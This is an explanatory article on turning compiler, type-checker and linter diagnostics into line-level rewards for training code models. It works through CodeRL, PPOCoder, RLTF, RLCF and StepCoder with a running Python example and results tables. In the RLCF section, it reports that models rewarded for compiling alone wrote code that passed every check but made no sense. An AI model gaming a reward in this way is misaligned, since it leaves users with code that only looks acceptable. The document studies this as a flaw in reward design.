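# Compiler, type-checker and linter diagnostics as line-level rewards for training code models

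## What do compilers, type checkers and linters report, and how does a report become a reward?

A diagnostic is a message from a compiler, type checker, linter or interpreter that reports a problem in a program and usually the place where the tool found it. Since about 2022, researchers have used diagnostics to train language models that write code. The model writes a program, a tool examines it, and the training procedure converts the tool's output into a reward or a penalty. Diagnostics are attractive mainly because they need no human grader and often don't require running the program. They also usually include a line number, whereas a failed test shows only that the program as a whole gave a wrong answer.

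Because a diagnostic includes a line number, training could penalize only the tokens on the faulty line. Such a line-level reward would come close to a judgement that one particular step is wrong. How close depends on what the tools check and how much of the information in their output is kept when it is converted into a number.

### What each tool examines

A parser checks that program text follows the grammar of the language. Given `while True print('Hello world')`, which lacks a colon after `True`, Python's parser stops with "SyntaxError: invalid syntax" and prints small arrows under `print`. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that the arrows mark where the parser detected the error, which is not always where the programmer has to fix it.

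A type checker works out what kind of value each expression has (a number, a string, a list of numbers) and checks that operations and function calls use compatible values. In C++ and Java, the compiler does this before it produces anything runnable. In Python, a separate, optional tool such as mypy does it. If a function is declared to return a decimal number but returns a string, mypy reports `Incompatible return value type (got "str", expected "float")`.

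Linters apply a list of rules about likely errors, risky constructs and style. Pylint's *used-before-assignment / E0601* documents a rule in the Python linter Pylint against using a variable before it has a value. In its example, a script prints `hello` one line before assigning it, and the message is "Using variable 'hello' before assignment". Many such rules are approximations. A companion rule covers variables that receive a value on only some branches. Pylint's *possibly-used-before-assignment / E0606* gives an example in which the code sets a variable under `if guarded():` and reads it under a second `if guarded():`. A static tool cannot determine whether `guarded()` returns the same value both times. If it does, the message is a false positive, a diagnostic on code with no real defect.

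A data-flow security analyzer follows values from places an outsider controls, such as a web form, to places where they could do harm, such as a database query. If code pastes raw form input into a query, GitHub's analyzer CodeQL reports "This SQL query depends on a user-provided value". The problem is a path through the program, and the message marks the query at the end of that path, though the repair may belong several functions earlier.

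Compilers, type checkers and linters perform static checks, which examine code without running it. An exception, by contrast, arises while the program runs, on one input and along the path that input took. The University of Cape Town's *Errors and exceptions* divides Python mistakes into syntax errors (which appear before the program runs), runtime errors and logical errors. Which mistakes are caught before the program runs depends on the language. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many errors that would stop a C++ program from compiling appear only at runtime in Java and Python.

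Papers on code models often call all of this "compiler feedback". *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase in its title and computes its reward from compilation and unit tests together. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refers to "compiler feedback from unit tests". Most of the error types that *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) attributes to the compiler are Python exceptions, such as an index out of range or a missing dictionary key. An improvement credited to compiler feedback may therefore come from tests, so it is worth checking which tool produced the signal before drawing conclusions about static checks.

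### A running example

The following function should return the mean of the positive numbers in a list.

```python
def mean_positive(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x >= 0:
            total += x
            count += 1
    return total / count
```

It contains two mistakes. The line `count = 0` is missing after line 2, and line 4 has `>=` where the task needs `>`.

A checker that tracks assignments reports line 6, with a message like Pylint's about using `count` before assignment. The statement reads `count` to add one to it, but `count` has no value yet. *Understanding UnboundLocalError in Python* (2011) explains that `+=` is a form of assignment and that a name that a function assigns is local to that function, so Python does not look for a `count` outside it.

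The same defect also causes errors at runtime. On the list `[4, 0]`, a recent version of Python stops at line 6 with an UnboundLocalError: "cannot access local variable 'count' where it is not associated with a value". Hadzhiev's *UnboundLocalError* lists the usual causes, including a variable assigned only if some condition holds. On the list `[-2]`, line 6 never runs, and line 7 raises the exception instead. One missing line therefore causes an error at line 6 or line 7, depending on the test, and the repair belongs in neither place.

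None of these tools reports the wrong comparison, because `x >= 0` is valid syntax, its types match, and thousands of correct programs contain it. With `count = 0` added, the function runs but returns 2.0 on `[4, 0]` instead of 4.0. Finding this error takes a test or a reader who knows that the task excludes zero.

### Reinforcement learning on programs

A language model writes a program as a sequence of tokens, pieces of text a few characters long. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability and samples one. Reinforcement learning treats this as a chain of decisions. Shojaee and colleagues define the state as the task description plus the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model. The model receives the reward when the program is complete.

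To learn from that reward, the training procedure samples a program $y$ for a task $x$, obtains its reward $R(x,y)$, and moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, roughly the expected reward on this task. The policy-gradient loss is the same expression without the gradient sign and with a minus in front. This is REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, in the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for language models. The bracket is the advantage, which measures how much better the program turned out than expected. The update pushes the probability of every token in the program up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

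Two refinements dominate current practice, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains a second network, called the value function or critic, to predict the future reward from each unfinished prefix, so that each token can receive its own advantage. It also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability under the new policy has moved too far from its probability under the old one, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. GRPO has no critic. It samples several programs for the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each program's reward, and usually divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If four samples receive rewards of −1, −0.6, −0.3 and +1, the mean is −0.225, and the advantages without the division are −0.775, −0.375, −0.075 and +1.225. Standard GRPO then gives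 every token in a sample the same advantage (*Ockhamareto*, 2026).

The method's weakness is that when `mean_positive` crashes, `total = 0` takes the same penalty as `count += 1`, even though it is correct. The method still works on average because `total = 0` also appears in programs that succeed, so over many samples its rewards and penalties partly cancel, while a token that reliably causes failure collects mostly penalties. But telling them apart takes many samples, and more as outputs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (the problem of deciding which tokens or actions earned a reward), calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nevertheless works on shorter outputs. An answer to an easy mathematics problem runs to about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem to 10,000 or 30,000. Agents that edit code over many turns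 routinely exceed 100,000 tokens, and there a single wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) likewise criticizes spreading one test result over a long program when the failure is local.

Outcome supervision evaluates the finished result, and process supervision evaluates the steps that led to it. Ye and colleagues define both for code. The reward in outcome supervision is zero at every token except the last, while process supervision gives a reward at the end of each line. Their line rewards come from a model they trained on lines that another language model had altered and that were then labelled using unit tests.

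A diagnostic looks like process supervision because it attaches to a line, but it carries less information. A judge of steps has to be able to approve a step as well as reject it, while a static tool only reports that a line breaks some rule. In `mean_positive`, neither line 2 nor line 4 gets a message, though only one of them is correct.

### The four-level scale

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the most influential early method for turning reports into rewards, did not use line numbers. It ran each sampled program against the task's unit tests and assigned a fixed reward to each of four possible outcomes. Variants of the running example can illustrate all four if the tests include a list such as `[4, 0]`.

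| Outcome | Reward | Variant of `mean_positive` |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | −1.0 | The colon after `for x in xs` is missing |
| Runtime error | −0.6 | The function as printed above |
| Failed test | −0.3 | `count = 0` is present, `>=` remains |
| All tests pass | +1.0 | `count = 0` is present, and line 4 has `>` |

The values are a heuristic that Shojaee and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Dou and colleagues all adopted. For datasets without unit tests, Shojaee and colleagues reduced the scale to +1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that does not.

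The scale sensibly treats a program that runs and gives a wrong answer as closer to success than one that does not parse, but it discards useful information. When the program crashed, Python printed a line number, the name of the variable and the reason for the crash, but the training procedure kept only the reward of −0.6. A program with one mistake in its last line gets the same reward as one that is nonsense throughout, if both crash. A program that fails one test of twenty also gets the same reward as one that fails all twenty. Le and colleagues note that a single stray space in Python can cause an indentation error, and that giving all tokens the same reward then heavily penalizes the correct parts of the program too.

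Le and colleagues also subtract a baseline, which is the reward of the program that the model writes when it always picks its most probable next token. Suppose that this program fails to parse and earns −1. The crashing `mean_positive` then has an advantage of −0.6 − (−1) = +0.4, and the update makes every token in it more probable, including those in `count += 1`, where `count` has no initial value. This is partly intended, since it lets a weak model learn from imperfect programs that are better than what it currently writes. But it also means that a whole-program reward can reinforce the line that a static checker would have marked.

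### First attempts at a richer signal

CodeRL's remedy was to train a critic, a smaller network that predicts which of the four outcomes a program will reach, given the task description and the program. The critic learned from programs sampled from the main model, CodeT5 with 770 million parameters, and labelled with their actual outcomes. During training, it pooled its internal representations of all the tokens to make one prediction per program. Afterwards, CodeRL skipped the pooling step and took a prediction at each token. The probability the critic assigns to the actual outcome at a token becomes that token's weight, and the training procedure multiplies the program's advantage by it. If the critic has learned that using a counter without a starting value tends to cause a crash, the tokens around line 6 of `mean_positive` should weigh more than those of line 2.

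This gives different tokens different amounts of the reward. But the weights are probabilities and cannot be negative, so a correct line in a failing program can at best receive a smaller penalty. The location of the error is also only the critic's estimate, because the reward did not use the crash line that the interpreter had printed. A separate repair model did receive the type of error along with the failed program, but this happened later, during answer generation, and did not affect the reward.

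Le and colleagues tested the critic on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, half of which form the test set. They measured pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves with a single program.

| Training of CodeT5 (770M) | pass@1 on APPS |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.00 |
| Further supervised training only | 1.50 |
| Same reward on all tokens | 1.62 |
| Weights that fall steadily from first token to last | 1.64 |
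| Weights from the critic | 2.20 |

The uniform reward left the model worse than before training. Part of the drop probably comes from the supervised loss used alongside it, since further supervised training alone made the model worse still. Adding the critic reversed the drop and raised the score slightly above where it started. On 5,000 test problems, though, the gain from 2.00% to 2.20% is only about ten more solutions, so the table supports the claim that uneven credit beats uniform credit much better than it supports any particular estimate of the gain. After training, fewer programs failed to compile and more crashed at runtime.

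A year later, Shojaee and colleagues' PPOCoder kept the four-level scale, switched to PPO, and added two comparisons with a reference solution. The first parses both programs into syntax trees and computes the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the model's program. The second builds a data-flow graph for each program, with an edge from each variable to any variable whose value depends on it, and computes the share of the reference's edges that also occur in the model's graph. A last term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its state before training.

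In the running example, these comparisons can catch a mistake that every static tool missed, because the reference solution contains the answer. The reference has `>` in line 4, so the subtree with `>=` finds no match and the syntax score drops. However, somebody must supply a correct program for every task, and an equally correct solution of a different shape, such as one line with `sum` and `len`, would score badly. The richer score also doesn't show where the mistake is. Shojaee and colleagues give the compiler signal and both matching scores at the final token, and rely on PPO's value function to spread them over the program.

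Shojaee and colleagues tested code completion by having the model supply the last 25 tokens of a Python function. With training, the share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share that matched the original code exactly went from 42.61% to 42.63%. They read the steady match rate as evidence that the model had not resorted to trivial code that compiles easily. That seems fair, but it is also true that nearly doubling the compilation rate brought almost no additional exact matches. Exact match is a harsh measure, since many correct completions differ from the original, and the task had no unit tests that could have shown whether more of the completions were correct.

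It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the compiler signal. The researchers tested different combinations of reward terms on Java-to-Python translation, and the compiler signal alone brought only a minor improvement. They suspect that a single result at the end of a program is too sparse to learn from. Adding the syntax-tree score helped more than adding the data-flow score, and all the terms together worked best.

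*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards for code by whether they come from tools such as compilers and tests, from comparison with a reference, or from a learned judge. The two early methods, CodeRL and PPOCoder, both started from a tool's report and threw most of it away. CodeRL then tried to make up for the loss with a learned judge, and PPOCoder with comparison with a reference.

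*Beyond Binary* (2026) classes both as early methods, from before DeepSeek-R1 combined large-scale reinforcement learning with step-by-step reasoning in text. Their models solved around 2% of APPS problems at the first attempt, so their figures are useful mainly for comparing reward schemes.

Recent papers still use staged rewards. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-32B with GRPO and gives −0.05 when the output contains no program, 0 when the program does not compile, +0.05 when it crashes, +0.10 for a wrong result and at least +0.15 for a correct one. The paper distinguishes between failures because of how GRPO computes advantages. If all eight samples for a task fail and earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) has similar stages, with 0.2 for a program that parses,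 0.4 for one that runs and 0.6 for one that prints anything. Passing tests earns the rest.

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists static-analysis flags, unit tests and compiler errors among the program-level rewards in use. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which deals with programming languages that have little training data, bases part of its reward on the number of compiler errors. A program that fails to compile gets a small positive reward that shrinks as the number of errors grows, regardless of where in the program they are.

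## How do RLTF and RLCF penalize the place where an error is reported?

CodeRL and PPOCoder reduced a tool's report to a score for the whole program. Two methods from 2023 also used the line number. RLTF (reinforcement learning from unit test feedback) runs Python programs on tests and puts an extra penalty on the line where Python reported an error. RLCF (reinforcement learning with coordinated feedback) compiles Java programs without running them and, in training, treats each faulty program as ending at its first error. Both methods improved the models they trained, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement came from using the error's location.

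### Which errors count against a line

Liu and colleagues sorted Python's errors by hand, according to where they thought the penalty should fall.

| Where RLTF puts the penalty | Python errors |
|---|---|
| The reported line | Index out of range, wrong type, wrong value, unexpected end of input, undefined name, missing dictionary key, missing package, division by zero, most syntax errors, anything not listed elsewhere |
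| The whole program | Timeout, recursion that goes too deep, syntax errors in programs that ran into the length limit |
| Nowhere | Wrong indentation, unclosed triple quotes |

RLTF penalizes a single line if repairing that line should stop the error from recurring. A timeout usually reflects the program's overall logic, so all tokens share the penalty. A program cut off at the length limit has a syntax error in its last line, but that line is no worse than the others. Indentation errors and unclosed quotes have so many possible causes that Liu and colleagues did not rely on the reported location.

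Most of these errors arise only when the program runs, but a linter or type checker could report some, such as an undefined name, without any tests. Liu and colleagues suggest static analyzers as an extension. They also list the hand-made table as a limitation, since another programming language would need a new one.

Python treats the UnboundLocalError in `mean_positive` as a kind of undefined-name error, so the penalty falls on the line that crashed (`count += 1` for the list `[4, 0]`) rather than where `count = 0` is missing. A later section covers how often the reported line and the faulty line differ.

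### Calculating the penalty

Each reward in RLTF applies to a stretch of the program from a start token $S$ to an end token $E$. The loss is

$$L=-R\sum_{t=S}^{E}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

For the four-level reward, $S$ and $E$ are the first and last tokens of the program. For the line penalty, they are the first and last tokens of the reported line, and $R$ is −0.3. Because $R$ is negative, the update makes the tokens in that line less probable.

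A line contains far fewer tokens than a program, so its penalty would count for little in the total. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply it by

$$\alpha=\frac{T}{E-S},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the program. Suppose that `mean_positive` has 60 tokens and that `count += 1`, with its indentation, has 5. Taking $E-S$ as the length of the line, $\alpha$ is 60/5 = 12, and each of the five tokens carries a weight of 12 × (−0.3) = −3.6. Together they carry −18, exactly as much as a penalty of −0.3 on all 60 tokens.

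The whole-program reward is added to this. As in CodeRL, a crash gets a reward of −0.6 and the procedure subtracts a baseline, but here the baseline is the reward of the best program the model has written so far for the same task. The combined weights depend heavily on that program's reward.

| Best earlier program | Its reward | Weight on each token of `count += 1` | Weight on every other token |
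|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | −1.0 | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| Wrong answer | −0.3 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| All tests passed | +1.0 | −5.2 | −1.6 |

The line penalty is most useful in the first row. The four-level reward alone would reinforce the crashing line there, as it could in CodeRL. RLTF makes that line less probable while still making the rest of the program more probable.

The weight $\alpha$ keeps the total penalty proportional to the length of the program, so a short line in a long program receives a very large penalty per token. If the same five-token line crashed in a 300-token program, each of its tokens would receive −18 instead of −3.6, though the mistake is no worse.

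RLTF adds two more terms to the loss. The first uses a pass-rate reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × (share of tests passed), applied equally to all tokens, so a program that passes half its tests gets +0.35. The baseline for this reward comes from the same best earlier program. The second is an ordinary supervised loss, which raises the probability of each token in a known correct solution.

### A penalty without a baseline

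The line penalty has no baseline because Liu and colleagues found it hard to define one. For the whole-program reward, an earlier program for the same task is an obvious baseline. But that program may have no line corresponding to `count += 1`, and even if it does, Python doesn't score lines that run without error.

As a result, the line term is always zero or negative. It adds no reward for `count += 1` in the many correct solutions that contain it, so only the other terms can offset a penalty on that line. If the best earlier program gave a wrong answer, a program that passes all tests gets a whole-program advantage of 1.0 − (−0.3) = +1.3 per token, so about three such successes offset one crash at −3.9. Once a passing program becomes the baseline, further passing programs have an advantage of zero, and only the supervised loss still makes `count += 1` more probable on that task.

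A penalty also doesn't indicate what the model should have written. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step that makes the chosen token $c$ less probable lowers its score in proportion to $1-p_c$ and raises the score of every other token $v$ in proportion to $p_v$, its current probability. Suppose that at the start of line 6 the model gave `count` a probability of 70% and `n` 20%. The penalty then raises the score of `n` the most, but `n += 1` crashes in the same way, because `n` has no initial value either. The repair is to insert `count = 0` before the loop. Those tokens are not on the reported line, or anywhere else in the program, so the penalty cannot raise their probability directly. The model has to learn the repair from correct solutions, either in the supervised data or among its own passing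 samples.

### What the line penalty added on APPS

Liu and colleagues trained CodeT5, the model CodeRL had used, and tested it on APPS. Half of the training steps were supervised. For the other half, copies of the model on three additional machines kept generating new programs, so the penalties applied to mistakes the model was still making. The researchers added the rewards one at a time. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests.

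| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30 | 3.39 | 4.68 | 10.51 | 17.80 |
| + whole-program reward | 1.37 | 3.50 | 4.92 | 10.63 | 18.31 |
| + line penalty | 1.41 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 11.08 | 19.32 |
| + pass-rate reward | 1.45 | 3.78 | 5.21 | 11.23 | 19.92 |

RLTF concludes that the line penalty contributed the largest improvement of the three rewards. That is true at pass@5, pass@100 and pass@1000, but the whole-program reward added more at pass@1 (0.07 points against 0.04) and pass@10 (0.24 against 0.18). On 5,000 problems, the line penalty's gain amounts to about two problems at pass@1 and roughly 50 at pass@1000, so a user who wants a working program from one attempt would hardly notice it.

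The order in which the researchers added the rewards may also matter, since a reward that comes second has less left to improve. The line penalty looks better in another experiment, which varied its size. With the penalty at zero, pass@1 was 1.31%. With values from −0.1 to −0.5, it was between 1.36% and 1.40%, with no trend. The 1.31% is so close to the supervised-only result that the whole-program reward was probably switched off in this experiment. If so, a line penalty of −0.3 alone did slightly better (1.40%) than the whole-program reward alone (1.37%). In the running example, the smallest and largest nonzero penalties correspond to −1.2 and −6.0 per token, so a fivefold difference in penalty size had no consistent effect.

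The full method improved a larger model more. With the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, pass@1 rose from 1.64% to 2.04% (about 20 more problems), and pass@1000 rose from 21.44% to 23.96%. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises it was not trained on, CodeT5 solved 30.4% at the first attempt with RLTF, compared with 25.7% with CodeRL and 26.1% with PPOCoder. These gains reflect RLTF as a whole, including its fresh samples and three rewards, because no experiment on CodeGen or MBPP removed only the line penalty.

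Comparisons with the figures in the CodeRL paper are risky. When Liu and colleagues tested the published CodeRL model with their own sampling settings, it solved 1.30% of APPS problems on the first attempt, compared with the 2.20% that Le and colleagues had reported. The supervised-only model in the table above also scored 1.30%, which makes the benefit of CodeRL's learned critic look doubtful.

Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 programs per APPS problem from CodeGen before and after training. After training, fewer programs stopped with an error and more passed, especially on the easiest problems, but more also ran to the end and gave a wrong answer. The drop in syntax errors was particularly clear. Timeouts rose slightly, because some programs that used to stop early now ran long enough to exceed the limit. `mean_positive` would likewise move from the error group to the wrong-answer group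 if the model learned to write `count = 0` but kept the wrong comparison.

The same asymmetry appears when a model reads the error messages directly instead of training on them. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) asked small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) to repair code using the output of failed runs. The models often fixed undefined names and syntax errors but rarely fixed failed assertions. A message about an undefined name on line 12 identifies what to change, whereas "expected 5, got 3" describes only the symptom. A line penalty can turn only the first kind of message into a training signal.

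### RLCF ends the program at the first error

In *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) set out to train a code model without tests, because most existing code has none. They call this training coarse-tuning because it comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning for a particular task. They took about 75,000 Java programs, cut each one off at a random point inside a method, and had the model write the rest of that method.

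Jain and colleagues supplemented the Java compiler's type checks with ErrorProne, a tool that finds further likely bugs during compilation, and a check for unused variables. If a program fails any check, the procedure deletes everything after the token where the first error is reported and gives a reward of −1 at the cut. In one of their examples, the model had declared an array `A` and a number `b`, then wrote `sum += B[a[i]]`. Java is case-sensitive, so neither `B` nor `a` exists. Training keeps the program through `sum += B` and discards the ten or so lines that follow.

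RLCF cuts the program where the compiler reports an error because a compile error almost always originates at or before that place. If a program calls `content.append(...)` and `content` has no such method, the compiler reports the error at `append`. The model may have chosen the wrong method, or it may have given `content` the wrong type many lines earlier. In either case, the code after the call is not the cause. The argument is weaker for unused variables, which RLCF penalizes at their declaration. A variable is unused only because the later code never uses it, and RLCF has deleted that code.

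Programs that compile go to a second model, the discriminator, which receives the task, the generated program and a reference solution, with the two programs unlabeled. It scores how plausible each program is, and the reward is the difference between the scores, mapped to the range from −1 to +1. The reward is positive if the generated program scores higher than the reference. Jain and colleagues use the discriminator because a compiler does not check whether a program addresses the task. When they trained with the compiler alone, the model produced code that passed every check but made no sense, a problem discussed in a later section.

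Most compilers accept only complete files, so RLCF has to let the model finish its program before cutting it off at the error. *Generative Compilation* (2026) avoids this for Rust by completing an unfinished program so that the standard compiler can check it. This catches many type and memory-safety errors close to where they arise. The paper uses the compiler's messages to guide a model while it writes, not to train it, but the same technique could let a method like RLCF stop generation at the error instead of deleting text afterwards.

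### How blame reaches earlier tokens

RLCF does not put the whole penalty on the last token that it keeps. It uses PPO, whose value function can pass blame backwards. If $V_t$ is that function's prediction just before token $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward for that token, the advantage is

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t.$$

The term $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected reward changed when the model wrote token $t$. At the last token, $V_{t+1}$ is zero because there is no later reward to predict. Jain and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $\lambda$ to 0.95, so the weight on later changes is multiplied by about 0.94 for each token further ahead.

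In a Java version of the running example, the declaration `int count = 0;` is missing, and the compiler reports an unknown symbol at `count`, about 20 tokens after the loop began with `for`. Suppose first that the value function has learned nothing and always predicts zero. Then `count` has an advantage of −1, a token 10 places earlier −0.54, and `for` −0.29. Blame simply fades with distance. (A further small penalty, for drifting from the original model, applies to every token and is left out here.)

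Now suppose the value function has learned that counting loops without a declared counter usually end in a compile error. Its prediction falls from +0.1 to −0.7 when the model writes `for`. The advantage of `for` is then about −0.8, and that of `count` only −0.3, because the value function had already predicted a likely error. A human reviewer would put the mistake in about the same place. The missing declaration has no tokens to penalize, but the model wrote `for` where the declaration should have been.

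RLTF cannot single out that decision, because its line term penalizes only the reported line and `for` gets the same whole-program weight as every other token. RLCF can if its value function is good enough, but a poor one will spread the penalty over whatever tokens precede the error. RLCF also leaves the tokens after the first error out of the update, so it penalizes neither correct code nor a second mistake there. RLTF gives those tokens the whole-program reward, as it does all the others.

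### Results of RLCF on Java problems

Jain and colleagues applied RLCF to three models. They fine-tuned each model on part of MBJP, a set of 966 short Java problems, and tested it on the rest. The table gives percentages before and after RLCF.

| Model | Compiles (one sample) | Passes tests (one sample) | Passes tests (best of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 60.68 → 71.82 | 4.54 → 5.08 | 11.34 → 13.40 |
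| CodeT5 770M | 56.44 → 62.68 | 4.17 → 6.32 | 9.27 → 16.49 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 44.42 → 53.10 | 1.88 → 2.03 | 7.21 → 10.82 |

Jain and colleagues emphasize that CodeT5's pass@100 rose from 9.27% to 16.49%, while the share of problems with at least one compiling program among 100 rose only from 91.23% to 92.78%. The percentages fit a test set of 194 problems, so the model solved 32 problems instead of 18, although only three more had a program that compiled. The researchers infer that RLCF made the model better at programming in general, not just at writing code that compiles.

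This seems right for CodeT5, but the compile rate over 100 samples is a poor way to show it. That rate was close to its ceiling from the start, and it counts a problem with one compiling program the same as a problem with ninety. With single samples, which are a fairer test, the share of CodeT5's compiling programs that also passed the tests rose from 7.4% to 10.1%. The same share fell from 7.5% to 7.1% for CodeGen and from 4.2% to 3.8% for GPT-2, so at one attempt these two models solved more problems only because more of their programs compiled.

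Results on MathQA, a set of word problems with simple arithmetic solutions, support the more optimistic reading. Nearly all programs compile there, so the compiler has little to correct, yet GPT-2's pass@1 rose from 3.26% to 7.71% and CodeT5's from 10.28% to 12.69%. CodeGen gained less, from 18.21% to 18.82%. But the improvement must then come mostly from the discriminator or the additional Java the models saw.

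Jain and colleagues compared RLCF with three other ways of training on the same Java programs. The first was ordinary supervised training. The second, which they call Bipolar Ramp, learns from the reference solution too, and lowers the probability of the one token where the model's own program failed to compile. The third was CodeRL with a reward of +1 for compiling and −1 for not compiling. They also ran RLCF with a discriminator that stayed fixed during training.

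| Training before fine-tuning | CodeGen: compiles | pass@1 | pass@100 | CodeT5: compiles | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.68 | 4.54 | 11.34 | 56.44 | 4.17 | 9.27 |
| Supervised on Java | 66.18 | 5.20 | 11.34 | 59.90 | 4.68 | 11.85 |
| Supervised + penalty on failing token | 66.83 | 5.03 | 12.88 | 63.90 | 5.93 | 12.88 |
| CodeRL, compiler only | 72.39 | 3.62 | 9.28 | 61.65 | 4.15 | 12.88 |
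| RLCF, fixed discriminator | 70.02 | 5.04 | 13.91 | 63.62 | 6.60 | 16.49 |
| RLCF | 71.82 | 5.08 | 13.40 | 62.68 | 6.32 | 16.49 |

On CodeT5, supervised training with a penalty on the failing token achieved about four fifths of RLCF's gain at pass@1 and half at pass@100. So a local penalty combined with correct examples is quite effective without reinforcement learning. On CodeGen, however, plain supervised training had the best pass@1, and the token penalty helped only at pass@100. Jain and colleagues think the supervised penalty fell behind because it overfitted. It acts on a single token, while RLCF gives every token up to the error its own advantage.

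With compilation success as its only reward, CodeRL raised CodeGen's compile rate more than any other method but lowered its pass@1 by almost a point. On CodeT5, it improved compilation while pass@1 stayed flat. Rewarding compilation alone is not enough to keep a model on its task, and the discriminator probably accounts for much of RLCF's advantage over CodeRL in this table.

RLCF needs reference solutions instead of tests, for both the discriminator and the supervised losses. It also needs programs that compile on their own. Static analysis slowed training, so Jain and colleagues used only standalone files without user-defined packages, which excludes most code in real projects.

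### Isolating the effect of the location

The most direct test of whether the error's location helps is an ablation in which Jain and colleagues kept the compiler and the discriminator but stopped cutting programs at the error. The model received its reward at the end of the full program, as in ordinary PPO. During training, this version of CodeT5 produced substantially more compile errors per program than the one trained with full RLCF, and more unused variables. So the location helped the model learn what the compiler flags. The experiment did not measure whether it also helped the model solve more problems.

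The later *RLSF* (2024) reports a much larger effect, but its comparison does not isolate the effect of locating errors. It trained the 2-billion-parameter model code-gemma-2b to turn pseudo-code into programs. The model reached a pass@1 of 12.77% with a reward of 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise, and 28.80% with token-level feedback based on which lines were syntactically correct. But the token-level feedback also included the share of tests passed, which the compile-only reward did not. Tests provide information about the task that a compiler lacks, so they may well explain most of the difference.

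RLTF's line penalty has not shown a clear advantage on stronger models either. In *FALCON*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) retrained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct with several methods. The original model scored 73.8% on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, and 74.9% on MBPP. RLTF raised these scores to 76.8% and 75.9%, while PPOCoder, which has no line penalty, raised them to 76.8% and 76.2%. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the line penalty may still help, but any benefit was too small to put RLTF ahead of PPOCoder.

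*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) combines the four-level scale with a reward for the share of tests passed, much as RLTF does. It applies both to the whole program and adds no penalty at the place where an error is reported.

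## What does StepCoder take from the compiler?

StepCoder never uses the location of an error, although its subtitle includes the phrase "compiler feedback" and it can look like the same kind of method as RLTF and RLCF. Its reward is CodeRL's four-level scale, which gives one number for the whole program. One of its two parts, Fine-Grained Optimization, is fine-grained because it records which lines ran during the unit tests.

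Later papers are often imprecise about what StepCoder takes from the compiler. *ACECODER* (2025) describes it as assigning rewards at a more granular level, and Li and colleagues, in their FALCON paper, credit it with "compiler feedback and segmental optimization". *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is more accurate. It says that the model starts from partial solutions and that training updates only the tokens of code that ran. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists StepCoder's reward as based on tests, with no syntax or static check. This is nearly right, but StepCoder gives its lowest reward only to programs that don't compile.

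### Starting from a partial solution

StepCoder's first part addresses the problem that models rarely solve hard tasks and so rarely earn a positive reward. Dou and colleagues treat the chance of writing a correct program as the product of the chances of getting each conditional statement right. Suppose a solution has three conditionals, and the model gets each right 30% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It then solves the task 2.7% of the time. StepCoder samples 16 programs per problem, and all 16 would fail about 64% of the time. If the model had to write only the last conditional, at least one of the 16 would almost certainly pass.

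StepCoder therefore lets the model begin near the end of a reference solution and moves the starting point back as the model improves. For each problem, it parses the reference solution and finds its conditional statements. If there are $E$ of them, the number of stages and the distance between starting points, counted in conditionals, are

$$n=\lceil\sqrt{E}\,\rceil,\qquad s=\left\lceil \frac{E}{n}\right\rceil .$$

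StepCoder trains on a solution with nine conditionals in three stages, with starting points three conditionals apart. In the first stage, the model receives the task and roughly the first two thirds of the solution, and writes the rest. StepCoder runs the combined program on the tests and assigns a reward from the four-level scale. The update excludes the given part because the model did not write it.

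A running success rate $\rho$ determines when the starting point moves. After each attempt, it becomes $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\rho$ if the program passed all tests and $(1-\alpha)\rho$ if it did not. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a threshold of 0.5, for example, seven successes in a row would be enough. StepCoder then resets $\rho$ to zero and moves the starting point back one stage. In the last stage, the model writes the whole program from the task description. (The printed algorithm would skip the middle stages, because it takes the smaller of the next stage number and zero. The text describes a gradual move, so this is presumably a slip for "larger".)

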